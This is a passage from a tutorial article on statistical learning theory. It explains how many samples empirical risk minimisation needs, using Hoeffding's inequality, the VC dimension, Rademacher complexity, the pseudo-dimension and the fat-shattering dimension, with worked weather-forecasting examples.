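# How many samples empirical risk minimisation needs: bounds from pseudo-dimension and fat-shattering dimension

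## Learning to predict numbers from a sample

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) learns from examples by computing the average error of each function in a fixed class on a sample, then picking a function with the smallest average. Statistical learning theory studies when the chosen function also does well outside the sample, and how large the sample has to be. The required size depends on how rich the class is. A class of only a few functions needs few examples, but no finite sample may be enough for a class that can fit anything. For functions that output numbers, the pseudo-dimension and the fat-shattering dimension are two measures of richness that give bounds on the sample size. Both are based on an older measure for yes-or-no functions, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

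### Risk, empirical risk and excess risk

A forecaster wants to predict the noon temperature from measurements made at dawn, such as pressure, wind and temperature. We rescale noon temperatures so that the coldest possible value is 0 and the hottest is 1. If the range is −10 °C to 40 °C, a difference of 0.1 is five degrees. Each day gives a pair (x, y), where x is the dawn measurements and y is the rescaled noon temperature. The forecaster has records of m past days, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), which we assume are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution over pairs (x, y). Everything below relies on this assumption, although real weather violates it because warm days tend to follow warm days.

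A candidate function f turns the measurements x into a forecast f(x) between 0 and 1. The class F might contain every linear formula in the measurements, with outputs clipped to [0,1]. A loss function scores each forecast. The absolute loss is |f(x) − y| and the squared loss is (f(x) − y)², so a forecast of 0.62 when y is 0.55 has an absolute loss of 0.07 and a squared loss of 0.0049. Among days with the same dawn measurements, forecasting the median noon temperature minimises the expected absolute loss, while forecasting the mean minimises the expected squared loss.

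The *risk* of f is its expected loss on a new day, and its *empirical risk* is its average loss over the archive:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)],  R̂(f) = (1/m) · Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

ERM outputs a function f̂ in F that minimises R̂. An infinite class may have no exact minimiser, so ERM may instead output a function whose R̂ is within a stated tolerance of the infimum over F. The *excess risk* of f̂ is R(f̂) minus the infimum of R(f) over F. A learner succeeds with accuracy ε and confidence 1−δ if the excess risk of its output is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample. Its sample complexity is the smallest sample size m for which this holds for every distribution.

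Excess risk is the sensible target because the best achievable risk is rarely zero. Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, open with a meteorologist who measures a few quantities and announces a 70% chance of rain. The next day it either rains or stays dry. Even if the weather is deterministic, a few imprecise measurements do not settle the outcome. For squared loss they show exactly how this unavoidable error drops out. Suppose rain (y = 1) follows the measurements x with probability c(x), and a function h forecasts h(x). The expected squared loss at x is

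c(x)(1 − h(x))² + (1 − c(x))h(x)² = c(x) − 2c(x)h(x) + h(x)².

Forecasting the true probability c(x) instead gives an expected squared loss of c(x) − c(x)². The expected loss from forecasting h(x) is larger by (h(x) − c(x))², and averaging over x gives R(h) − R(c) = E[(h(x) − c(x))²]. If c belongs to F, the excess risk of h is therefore its mean squared distance from c, however unpredictable the weather is.

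F may not contain the true relationship between examples and labels. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, use the word *agnostic* for learning with virtually no assumption about how the labels y arise, though they still assume that examples are independent. The learner's risk has to come within ε of that of the best function in a comparison class, even if that function predicts poorly. In *realizable* learning, by contrast, some function in F gives every label exactly, so the smallest possible risk is zero.

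From here on, we assume that forecasts, labels and losses lie in [0,1]; any other bounded range can be rescaled to this one. Without a bound, a function could take an enormous value with a tiny probability, and a sample that missed the rare case would give almost no information about the function's expectation. We also assume that the classes are measurable in the mild sense that the largest gap between average and expectation over F is a random variable. Countable classes satisfy this when their members are measurable.

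### Why a function chosen afterwards needs more data

Fix one function f before looking at the archive. Its losses on the m days are then independent numbers in [0,1] with mean R(f), and the question is how far their average can stray. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, answers it. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, a sum S of independent variables, the i-th of them confined to [aᵢ, bᵢ], satisfies

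P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2t² / Σᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

Here every interval has length 1. Putting t = mε gives

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ once m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,060 days. The number of days needed is much more sensitive to ε than to δ. Lowering δ to one in a million raises it only to 2,902, while lowering ε to 0.01 with the original δ raises it to 26,492.

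The same calculation extends to any finite class. The probability that any of M functions has a misleading average is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, so m ≥ ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²) is enough for all of them. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a million candidate formulas need 3,823 days, less than four times as many as for one formula.

The single-function bound does not apply to f̂, because the learner chose f̂ for its small losses on these particular days, so those losses are no longer independent draws with mean R(f̂). Suppose the archive records only whether noon was warmer than usual, and each day's outcome is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. A rule that guesses at random gets all ten days right with probability 1/1024. Among a thousand such rules guessing independently, at least one gets all ten right with probability about 62%. If one does, ERM selects a rule with empirical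 risk 0 and true risk 1/2.

With an infinite class, the failure can persist at every sample size. Let x be a single pressure reading with a continuous distribution, so that no reading repeats, and let the noon temperature vary continuously between 0.4 and 0.6. The class F contains the constant forecast 0.5 and every function that is 0 except at finitely many readings. One of these functions is a lookup table that returns the recorded temperature at each reading in the archive and 0 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is zero, so ERM chooses it over the constant. On a new day the reading is, with probability 1, absent from the table, so the forecast is 0 and the absolute loss is at least 0.4. The constant has a risk of at most 0.1, so ERM has an excess risk of at least 0.3, however many days the archive covers.

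Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, give the open subsets of the interval [0,1] as a class of events with the same defect. Open intervals of tiny total length can cover any finite set of sample points. If the points come from the uniform distribution, the union of those intervals is an event that occurred in every trial but has probability close to zero.

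### Shattering and the binary benchmark

One way to measure the richness of a class of binary functions, those with values 0 and 1, is by how many points it can memorise. Such a class *shatters* the points x₁, …, x_d if, for each of the 2^d ways to label them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

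Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues work out the VC dimension of several classes in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. The class of functions that equal 1 on an interval of the real line and 0 elsewhere has VC dimension 2. It shatters two points because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. It cannot shatter three because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Unions of at most s intervals have dimension 2s, and half-spaces in n-dimensional space have dimension n + 1. A finite class of M functions has dimension at most log₂ M, since shattering d points takes 2^d different functions.

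The VC dimension of a class is at least d if the class shatters some set of d points, and smaller than d if it shatters no such set. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that this limits the growth function N(r), the largest number of different labellings that the class produces on any r points. Either N(r) = 2^r for every r, or N(r) ≤ rⁿ + 1 for every r ≥ 1, where n is the smallest sample size for which N(n) < 2ⁿ. When the VC dimension is d, n equals d + 1, and an infinite class behaves on a sample like a finite one whose size grows only polynomially with the sample size.

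Their sample bound puts this count where the finite argument had M. For m ≥ 2/ε², the probability that some event in the class has a sample frequency more than ε away from its probability is at most

4·N(2m)·exp(−ε²m/8).

For the rays x ≤ a on the real line, N(r) = r + 1. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a sample size of about 56,400, compared with 1,060 from Hoeffding's inequality for one event fixed in advance. A factor of 16 in this difference comes from the constant in the exponent, which is 1/8 in the formula and 2 in Hoeffding's inequality. The rest comes from the larger factor in front of the exponential.

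Constants aside, this line of argument gives a sample size of order (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² for VC dimension d. Later proofs removed the factor ln(1/ε) by approximating the class at many scales at once. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, state the resulting optimal worst-case sample complexity as

Θ((d + ln(1/δ))/ε²).

The symbol Θ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. They bound the sample size needed for *uniform convergence*, which means that, for any distribution, with probability at least 1−δ, every function in the class has a sample average within ε of its expectation. Uniform convergence is enough for ERM to succeed. The formula is the benchmark for bounds on real-valued classes. It adds the dimension and the confidence term instead of multiplying them. For half-spaces in ten dimensions, d is 11,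 and reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises d + ln(1/δ) from 15.6 to 24.8.

Realizable learning can need far smaller samples, and an example from Blumer and colleagues shows why. A learner sees the heights and weights of randomly chosen men, each marked as being of medium build or not, and the true rule is an unknown rectangle in the height–weight plane. The learner outputs the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so its errors fall between the two. If the true rectangle has probability below ε, the error is already below ε. Otherwise, the proof marks off a strip inside the true rectangle along each side, with probability at least ε/4. Once the sample has a point in all four strips, the error is at most ε. A given strip stays empty with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so m ≥ (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples suffice for error at most ε with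 probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 480 examples.

Fewer examples are enough here because the learner only has to hit regions of probability about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε draws, whereas estimating an average to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε². For an arbitrary class of VC dimension d in the realizable setting, Blumer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class consistent with the sample has error at most ε once the sample size m reaches the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε). Rectangles in the plane have d = 4, and the general formula then requires 5,135 examples where the direct argument needed 480, because the formula uses only the dimension of the class and ignores its shape.

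### Why real values need another dimension

Shattering as defined above applies to labels of 0 and 1, but a temperature forecast is a number such as 0.62. Counting the functions in the class doesn't help either. Kearns and Schapire point out that the class is usually infinite even when the set of possible inputs is finite, because the predicted values can vary continuously.

If we cut every forecast at 0.5 and record only whether it lies above or below, the VC dimension of the resulting binary class can be too low or too high to indicate how many samples are needed. If all the forecasts lie between 0 and 0.4, the cut turns the whole class into a single constant function of VC dimension 0, although the original class may be able to fit any archive of temperatures in that range exactly. The dimension is too high for the class of all functions whose values stay within one millionth of 0.5. After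 the cut, this class shatters any number of points, but replacing one of its functions by another changes the absolute loss on any day by at most two millionths, so a sample large enough for the constant 0.5 serves the whole class almost equally well. Fixing the first problem requires cuts at other heights, which may differ from point to point, and fixing the second requires a minimum size below which differences are ignored.

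### Origins

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) stresses that learning machines were the motive from the start: the three-page announcement describes a uniform law of large numbers as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah also published versions of the combinatorial bound on the growth function, and Sauer's was sharper. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires error at most ε with probability at least 1−δ and also limits computing time. Blumer and colleagues connected the two lines of work in 1989 by proving that distribution-free learning in Valiant's setting is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

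Kearns and Schapire credit David Pollard, David Haussler and others with developing the pseudo-dimension as a tool for uniform convergence for real-valued functions. Haussler also recast PAC learning in terms of statistical decision theory, with an arbitrary joint distribution over x and y and a general loss. This is the framework of risk and excess risk used here. Kearns and Schapire applied this framework to probabilistic forecasts, in the paper to which Alon and colleagues trace the fat-shattering dimension.

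## How uniform convergence makes empirical risk minimisation succeed

The proof that uniform convergence is enough for ERM to succeed takes three lines. But it is the average losses that must converge, so we still have to turn a bound for the class of forecasts into one for the class of losses.

### What it means for ERM to learn a class

Fix a loss function, an accuracy ε and a confidence 1−δ. ERM learns the class F to this accuracy and confidence if there is a number m₀ such that, for every sample size m ≥ m₀ and every distribution D over pairs (x, y), the following holds with probability at least 1−δ over the sample:

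every minimiser f̂ of R̂ over F satisfies R(f̂) ≤ inf_{f∈F} R(f) + ε.

The class is learnable by ERM if such an m₀ exists for every ε and δ between 0 and 1.

The number m₀ may depend on F, ε and δ, but not on D, which the forecaster doesn't know. If m₀ could depend on D, the property would be much weaker. Let the inputs be the positive integers, let F contain every function from them to {0,1}, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Under any single distribution ERM eventually succeeds, because finitely many integers carry nearly all the probability and the better label for each is clear from a large enough sample. But no m₀ works for all distributions. Given m, suppose the probability is spread evenly over 10m integers and every label is 0. A sample of size m contains at most m different integers, so ERM may choose the function that is 0 on those and 1 everywhere else,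 which has empirical risk 0 but risk at least 0.9.

The constant function 0 also minimises the empirical risk on that sample, and its true risk is 0. If the definition required only that some minimiser be good, success would depend on how the software breaks ties. No tie-breaking rule would make empirical risk minimisation succeed on this class, because if coin tosses fix the labels before the sampling starts, any rule gets about half of the unseen integers wrong.

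*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) studies universal learning, a weaker guarantee in which the rate may depend on the distribution. It also describes an intermediate notion, due to Benedek and Itai, in which the rate may depend on the true function but not on the distribution of the inputs.

Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (1997), express the order of the quantifiers through a limit. They call a class ε-learnable if, for some procedure that outputs members of the class, the supremum over all distributions of the probability that the excess risk exceeds ε tends to 0 as the sample grows. The definition allows any such procedure, and their proof uses ERM. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026), write out the quantifiers for uniform convergence in the same order, with one sample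 size for all distributions. However, they allow a deviation of γ + ε, where γ is an error that more data need not remove. Setting γ = 0 gives uniform convergence as defined earlier.

### The proof

Suppose that, on a particular sample, every f in F satisfies |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ ε/2. Let f̂ minimise R̂, and let f be any function in F. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε/2
  ≤ R̂(f) + ε/2
  ≤ R(f) + ε.

The first line applies the assumption to f̂. This is valid even though f̂ depends on the sample, because the assumption holds for all functions at once. The second line holds because no function has a smaller empirical risk than f̂, and the third applies the assumption to f. Since f was arbitrary, R(f̂) is at most inf R + ε, whether or not any function attains the infimum.

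The only random part of this argument is whether the sample satisfies the assumption. If it does with probability at least 1−δ, then with at least that probability every minimiser has excess risk at most ε. *Complexity Regularization and Local Metric Entropy* (2016) states an equivalent result for squared loss, bounding the excess risk by twice the largest deviation over the class.

The factor of two is necessary. Suppose formula A has risk 0.40 and formula B has risk 0.50, but both have an average loss of 0.45 on the archive. Each average is off by 0.05, and ERM may pick B, whose excess risk is 0.10. The forecaster can still estimate B's risk from its average loss on the archive, since uniform convergence puts the two within ε/2 of each other.

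Software often stops before it reaches an exact minimiser. If R̂(f̂) exceeds the infimum of R̂ by up to τ, the second line gains a term τ, and deviations of at most η then give an excess risk of at most 2η + τ. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues set both η and τ to ε, which gives a bound of 3ε. To bring the bound back to ε with η = τ, both must be ε/3. Sample sizes grow like 1/η², so this takes 2.25 times as many examples as exact minimisation. A tighter tolerance of τ = ε/10 leaves η = 0.45ε and takes about 23% more examples than exact minimisation. When data are expensive, it may be worth running the optimiser longer.

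The proof needs less than two-sided uniform convergence. Its first line requires R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε/2 for every f, because f̂ depends on the sample. Its third line requires R̂(f) ≤ R(f) + ε/2 only for the function used as a comparison. If F has a best function f*, it does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single function gives this bound. (If no function attains the infimum, the comparison can be a function fixed before the sample is drawn whose risk is slightly above the infimum, with the difference added to ε.) Functions other than f* can have sample averages far above their risks without affecting the proof, so ERM can succeed for some classes in which two-sided convergence fails.

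### A finite class

For a class of M functions with losses in [0,1], putting ε/2 in place of ε in the earlier bound for finite classes gives

m ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(2M/δ).

With M = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample size is 200·ln(40,000), which rounds up to 2,120. Getting all the averages within 0.1 of their expectations would take 530 examples, and halving the permitted deviation to 0.05 multiplies that number by four.

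The one-sided argument needs slightly fewer examples. ERM can fail only if the average of f* is too high or the average of one of the other M − 1 functions is too low. These are M one-sided events, each with probability at most exp(−mε²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, so the 2 inside the logarithm disappears and 1,981 examples suffice.

Any class that a computer stores is finite, so the formula always applies in principle. For example, there are at most 2³²⁰ linear functions with ten 32-bit coefficients, and the bound for this class at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is 45,100 examples. Storing each coefficient in 64 bits raises the bound to 89,461, although the extra digits may hardly change any forecast. The bound rises because nearly identical functions are counted separately, which is the main reason to replace the count with a cover or a dimension.

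### From forecasts to losses

R̂(f) is an average of losses, so uniform convergence has to hold for the loss class, which consists of the functions (x, y) ↦ loss(f(x), y) with f in F. Uniform convergence for F means only that the mean forecast over the archive is close to the mean forecast over all days.

If the loss is discontinuous, ERM can fail even when averages converge uniformly over F. Let the inputs again be the positive integers, and let F contain every function whose value at x is either 0 or 2⁻ˣ. Beyond x = 10 all the values are below 0.0005, so up to that error F behaves like a class on ten points, and its averages converge uniformly. Now let the loss be 0 for an exactly correct forecast and 1 for any other, and let every label be 0. Each function then has loss 1 where it is positive and 0 elsewhere. The loss class for these labels therefore contains every binary function on the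 integers, and ERM fails as it did above.

Absolute and squared loss don't jump. For forecasts s and t and a label y, all in [0,1],

| |s − y| − |t − y| | ≤ |s − t|,
|(s − y)² − (t − y)²| = |s − t|·|s + t − 2y| ≤ 2|s − t|.

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. Absolute loss is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the forecast and squared loss is 2-Lipschitz.

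Because of this property, a cover of F yields a cover of the loss class. A cover is a finite set of functions that approximates every member of a class to within a given radius at every sample point. If g is within ε/2 of f at xᵢ, their squared losses at (xᵢ, yᵢ) differ by at most ε. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the loss class has a cover of radius ε with no more functions than the smallest cover of F of radius ε/2. Under absolute loss, the radius stays the same. The argument holds for any labels, so noisy labels never make the cover larger, and a bound that depends only on F can be used for agnostic learning.

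The same reasoning works in more elaborate settings. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) uses only the 1-Lipschitz property of absolute loss to carry over a sequential kind of cover. Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, treat functions built from k others, such as their maximum or mean. If the combining rule changes by at most L times the largest change in its inputs, covers of the k classes with radius t/L combine into a cover of radius t, whose size is at most the product of their sizes. Sample bounds depend on the logarithm of a cover's size, which for the combined cover is at most the sum of the k logarithms. Aiyer and colleagues prove a version for uniform convergence itself, in which the combined class converges with the same residual error γ as its parts when L = 1.

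### Rademacher complexity and contraction

Another way to measure a class on a sample is to test how well it fits pure noise. Let σ₁, …, σₘ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The (empirical) Rademacher complexity of F on the points x₁, …, xₘ is

Rad(F) = E_σ [ sup_{f∈F} (1/m)·Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

A single function has complexity 0 because the signs average to zero. The class of all binary functions on m distinct points has complexity 1/2 because, for any choice of signs, some function equals 1 exactly where the sign is positive, and on average half of the signs are positive.

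Write 𝓛 for the loss class and ℓ_f for the loss function of f. The complexity of 𝓛 controls how far the true risk can exceed the empirical risk. To see why, draw a second, independent sample z′₁, …, z′ₘ alongside the original z₁, …, zₘ, and let R̂′ be the average loss on it. Since R(f) is the expectation of R̂′(f), and the supremum of an expectation never exceeds the expectation of the supremum,

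E sup_f [R(f) − R̂(f)] ≤ E sup_f [R̂′(f) − R̂(f)] = E sup_f (1/m)·Σᵢ [ℓ_f(z′ᵢ) − ℓ_f(zᵢ)].

Both examples in a pair come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes the sign of the i-th term without changing the expectation. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign σᵢ. Bounding the two halves of the sum separately gives an upper bound of 2·E[Rad(𝓛)], where the expectation is over samples.

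Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/m, so the gap is unlikely to be far above its expectation. The same is true of Rad(𝓛). With probability at least 1−δ, every f in F then satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2·Rad(𝓛) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, use a bound of this form for learning when an adversary may corrupt the test inputs. The bound is one-sided, in the direction that ERM needs for the whole class, and it depends on the sample at hand rather than the worst possible one. For small finite classes it is looser than the union bound. A thousand functions on 2,120 points have complexity at most √(ln(1,000)/(2·2,120)), about 0.040, and with δ = 0.05 the bound allows a gap of 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the union bound. Its advantage is that it can also be used for infinite classes, where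 a union bound over the functions cannot.

The contraction inequality takes Rademacher complexity from F to 𝓛. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the forecast, then Rad(𝓛) ≤ L·Rad(F). The proof replaces the losses by forecasts one example at a time. Write φ(u) for the loss of forecast u on the first example, hold the other signs fixed, and let A(f) be the sum that the other examples contribute. Averaging over σ₁ = +1 and σ₁ = −1 gives

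½·sup_{f,g} [A(f) + A(g) + φ(f(x₁)) − φ(g(x₁))] ≤ ½·sup_{f,g} [A(f) + A(g) + L·|f(x₁) − g(x₁)|].

Exchanging f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value without changing the supremum. This leaves the average over σ₁ of sup_f [A(f) + σ₁·L·f(x₁)], where L times the forecast has replaced the loss on the first example. Repeating the step for the other examples and dividing by m proves the inequality. Absolute loss therefore never increases the complexity, and squared loss at most doubles it.

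### The dimension of the loss class

The pseudo-dimension of F is the largest number of points, each with its own threshold, on which functions in F realise every above/below pattern. Subtracting the label from the forecast only moves the thresholds. Taking the absolute value can raise the dimension, because one threshold on the loss corresponds to two on the forecast. The loss at (x, y) is at least t if f(x) ≥ y + t or f(x) ≤ y − t.

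Suppose F has pseudo-dimension d ≥ 1 and the absolute losses realise all 2ⁿ patterns on n examples. Each pattern is determined by where the forecasts lie relative to 2n thresholds. Sauer's bound on the growth function allows at most (2en/d)^d arrangements relative to 2n thresholds, where e ≈ 2.718, so 2ⁿ ≤ (2en/d)^d. At n = 5d this would require 32 ≤ 10e ≈ 27.2, which is false, and the inequality also fails for larger n. The loss class therefore has pseudo-dimension below 5d. The same holds for squared loss, since (f(x) − y)² ≥ t means |f(x) − y| ≥ √t. Baraud, Birgé and Sart (2014), in *A new method for estimation and model selection*, prove a more general bound, with factor 9.41, for composing a class with any function that rises to a single peak and then falls.

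The transfer is unnecessary when the class already consists of losses. In *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026), the class contains one loss for each setting of the parameters that the learner tunes, so the theorem on ERM uses the pseudo-dimension of that class directly.

The fat-shattering dimension, which counts only patterns that clear the thresholds by a margin, is harder to carry over from forecasts to their losses. A forecast may lie too close to a threshold to count as either above or below, which leaves gaps in the pattern. Attias and colleagues claimed that absolute loss multiplies this dimension by at most 8, but their proof wrongly assumed that the gaps can always be filled without increasing the VC dimension. Attias and Kontorovich corrected the mistake, citing classes with gaps that have VC dimension 1 but have infinite VC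 dimension however the gaps are filled.

Their own theorem on maxima gives a valid bound, because |f(x) − y| is the larger of f(x) − y and y − f(x). If F has fat-shattering dimension d ≥ 1 at some scale, the absolute-loss class has dimension at most 50d·ln²(180d) at the same scale. For d = 10 that is about 28,000, though they did not try to optimise the constants. They pose as an open problem whether the squared logarithm can be removed, which would make the bound here a constant multiple of d. Sample bounds can avoid this question by first bounding the size of covers of F and then converting them to covers of the loss class.

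### Unbounded losses

If losses range over [0, H] instead of [0, 1], dividing them by H turns an error of ε into an error of ε/H. The finite-class bound becomes (2H²/ε²)·ln(2M/δ), so the example with a thousand functions needs 211,933 samples when H = 10. The bound for infinite classes in *Provably tuning the ElasticNet across instances* (2022) has the same factor (H/ε)², together with a logarithm of H/ε. Both bounds become useless as H grows without limit.

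ERM itself can fail when labels can be arbitrarily large, so a better proof would not fix the problem. Let F contain only the constant forecasts 0 and 1, and use squared loss with an unbounded label y, such as flood damage. Suppose y is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected value of y is then 1, and the risk of forecasting 1 is exactly 1 lower than the risk of forecasting 0. For a sample of size m, take p = 1/(100m). With probability at least 99%, the sample contains no flood and ERM chooses 0, which has excess risk 1. Such a distribution exists for every m. Limits on the tails or moments of y can restore a guarantee, but only for distributions that satisfy them.

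The same labels cause no problem under absolute loss, because the losses of two forecasts in [0,1] differ by at most 1 whatever y is. Subtracting the loss of one fixed function in F from the loss of every function in F changes neither ERM's choice nor the excess risk. The resulting differences lie between −1 and 1, so the theory for bounded functions applies to them.

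## Pseudo-dimension and the sample size it gives

The bound for finite classes does not apply to infinite ones, and for a class stored on a computer it grows with every extra digit in the coefficients. A better measure of richness is how freely the functions can vary from one point to another. The pseudo-dimension measures this based only on whether a function lies above or below a height chosen for each point.

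### One threshold for each point

A class F *pseudo-shatters* the points x₁, …, x_d if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_d such that, for every subset E of {1, …, d}, some function f in F satisfies

f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ for i in E, and f(xᵢ) < rᵢ for i not in E.

The thresholds may differ from point to point, but the same thresholds must work for all 2^d subsets. The pseudo-dimension Pdim(F) is the size of the largest set that F pseudo-shatters, or infinity if F pseudo-shatters arbitrarily large sets. For functions with values 0 and 1, it equals the VC dimension.

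Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, call the thresholds witnesses and write f(xᵢ) > rᵢ where the definition above has f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ. The dimension is the same under both definitions. Because 2^d functions are enough to shatter d points, there is a gap at each point between the lowest function value that counts as above the threshold and the highest that counts as below, and we can move the threshold within that gap. They also note that a finite class of M functions has pseudo-dimension at most log₂ M, for the same reason as in the binary case.

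Straight lines f(x) = a + bx have pseudo-dimension 2. A line can take any two values at two points, so lines can produce all four patterns of above and below the thresholds there. At three points, lines cannot produce every pattern, whatever thresholds we choose. A line's value at the middle point is a weighted average of its values at the outer two. Let r̄ be the same weighted average of the outer thresholds. If the middle threshold is at most r̄, no line can be above at both ends and below in the middle. If it is greater than r̄, no line can be below at both ends and above in the middle.

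The pseudo-dimension of F is also the VC dimension of the class of regions under the graphs of functions in F. The region under the graph of f consists of the pairs (x, t) with t ≤ f(x), so it contains (xᵢ, rᵢ) exactly when f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ. If F pseudo-shatters some points, the regions therefore shatter the corresponding pairs. Conversely, suppose the regions shatter a set of pairs. No two of these pairs can share the same x, because any region that contains the higher one also contains the lower one, so F pseudo-shatters the x values. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) uses these regions to define the pseudo-dimension.

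This equivalence lets us use Sauer's bound on the growth function. If Pdim(F) = d, then F produces at most (ek/d)^d above/below patterns on any k ≥ d points, each with a fixed threshold.

### Vector spaces and non-decreasing functions

If V is a vector space of functions with linear dimension d, then Pdim(V) = d. *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), a doctoral thesis, credits Richard Dudley with this theorem, which justifies the name "pseudo-dimension".

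The upper bound generalises the argument for three points on a line. Take any d + 1 points. The vectors (f(x₁), …, f(x_{d+1})), for f in V, form a subspace of dimension at most d, so there is a non-zero vector w with Σᵢ wᵢf(xᵢ) = 0 for every f in V. By changing the sign of w if necessary, we can assume some wᵢ is positive. For any thresholds rᵢ, let c = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ. If some f in V were above the thresholds wherever wᵢ > 0 and below them elsewhere, then 0 = Σᵢ wᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ c. If another function in V were below the thresholds wherever wᵢ > 0 and above them elsewhere, then 0 < c. These cannot both hold, so V does not pseudo-shatter the points.

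For the lower bound, we choose d points one at a time. While there are fewer than d points, some non-zero function in V vanishes at all of them, and we add a point where that function does not vanish. Functions in V take every combination of values at these d points, so they produce every pattern around thresholds of 0.

Polynomials of degree at most q in one variable therefore have pseudo-dimension q + 1. *Statistical optimality conditions for compressive ensembles* (2021) gives k + 1 for linear formulas in k inputs with a constant term. It also states that applying a fixed non-decreasing function to every output does not raise the pseudo-dimension. This holds because if h is non-decreasing and h(f(x)) ≥ r > h(g(x)), then f(x) > g(x), so some threshold on the original values separates the same functions. Clipping is non-decreasing, so the forecaster's class of clipped linear formulas in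 ten measurements has pseudo-dimension at most 11, however many digits each coefficient has.

The agreement with the number of coefficients is special to linear families. The functions sin(ax) have one coefficient, a, but their pseudo-dimension is infinite.

The non-decreasing functions from [0,1] to [0,1] also have infinite pseudo-dimension. For any n, put xᵢ = rᵢ = i/(n+1) for i = 1, …, n. For any subset E of the indices, let f(xᵢ) be rᵢ if i is in E, and rᵢ − 1/(2(n+1)) if it is not. Lowering a value by half the spacing keeps it above the previous one, so a non-decreasing step function passes through all the values. Every pattern is therefore possible at n points, but the functions that produce the patterns differ by less as n grows.

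### One common threshold

Vapnik proposed a version with a single threshold α for all the points. In their 1997 paper on scale-sensitive dimensions, Alon and colleagues call this the V-dimension and the pseudo-dimension the P-dimension. A single threshold is a special case of separate ones, so the V-dimension is never larger than the pseudo-dimension.

The V-dimension can be much smaller than the pseudo-dimension. If a non-decreasing function is at least α at one point, it is also at least α at every point further right, so the class of non-decreasing functions cannot shatter two points using the same threshold α for both. Its V-dimension is therefore 1, although its pseudo-dimension is infinite.

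A third convention fixes one threshold per function instead of one per point. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) uses the VC dimension of the binary functions that equal 1 where f(x) ≥ t and 0 elsewhere, for every f in the class and every real t. For non-decreasing functions this is again 1. But it can be infinite even when the pseudo-dimension is 1. For example, list the finite sets of positive integers as E₁, E₂, …, and let f_k be 2⁻ᵏ on E_k and ¾·2⁻ᵏ elsewhere. Each function lies below the previous one everywhere, so given a threshold at each of two points, one function cannot be above only the first threshold while another is above only the second. The pseudo-dimension is therefore 1. But the set where f_k(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ is exactly E_k, so the binary functions include the indicator of every finite set.

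### The standard sample bound

Let G be a class of functions with values in [0, H] and finite pseudo-dimension, and let 0 < ε ≤ H/2. With probability at least 1−δ, every function in G has a sample average within ε of its expectation once the sample size reaches

m = O( (H/ε)² · (Pdim(G)·ln(H/ε) + ln(1/δ)) ).

Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2016), in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*, state the bound in this form and cite Anthony and Bartlett's textbook, *Neural Network Learning* (1999). For H = 1 it has the same form as their bound for binary classes, with the pseudo-dimension in place of the VC dimension. Gupta and Roughgarden state it without the factor ln(H/ε). Removing that factor requires a finer proof by chaining. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (2023) removes the corresponding factor from bounds that use the fat-shattering dimension.

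For ERM, G is the loss class and ε/2 takes the place of ε.

### The proof

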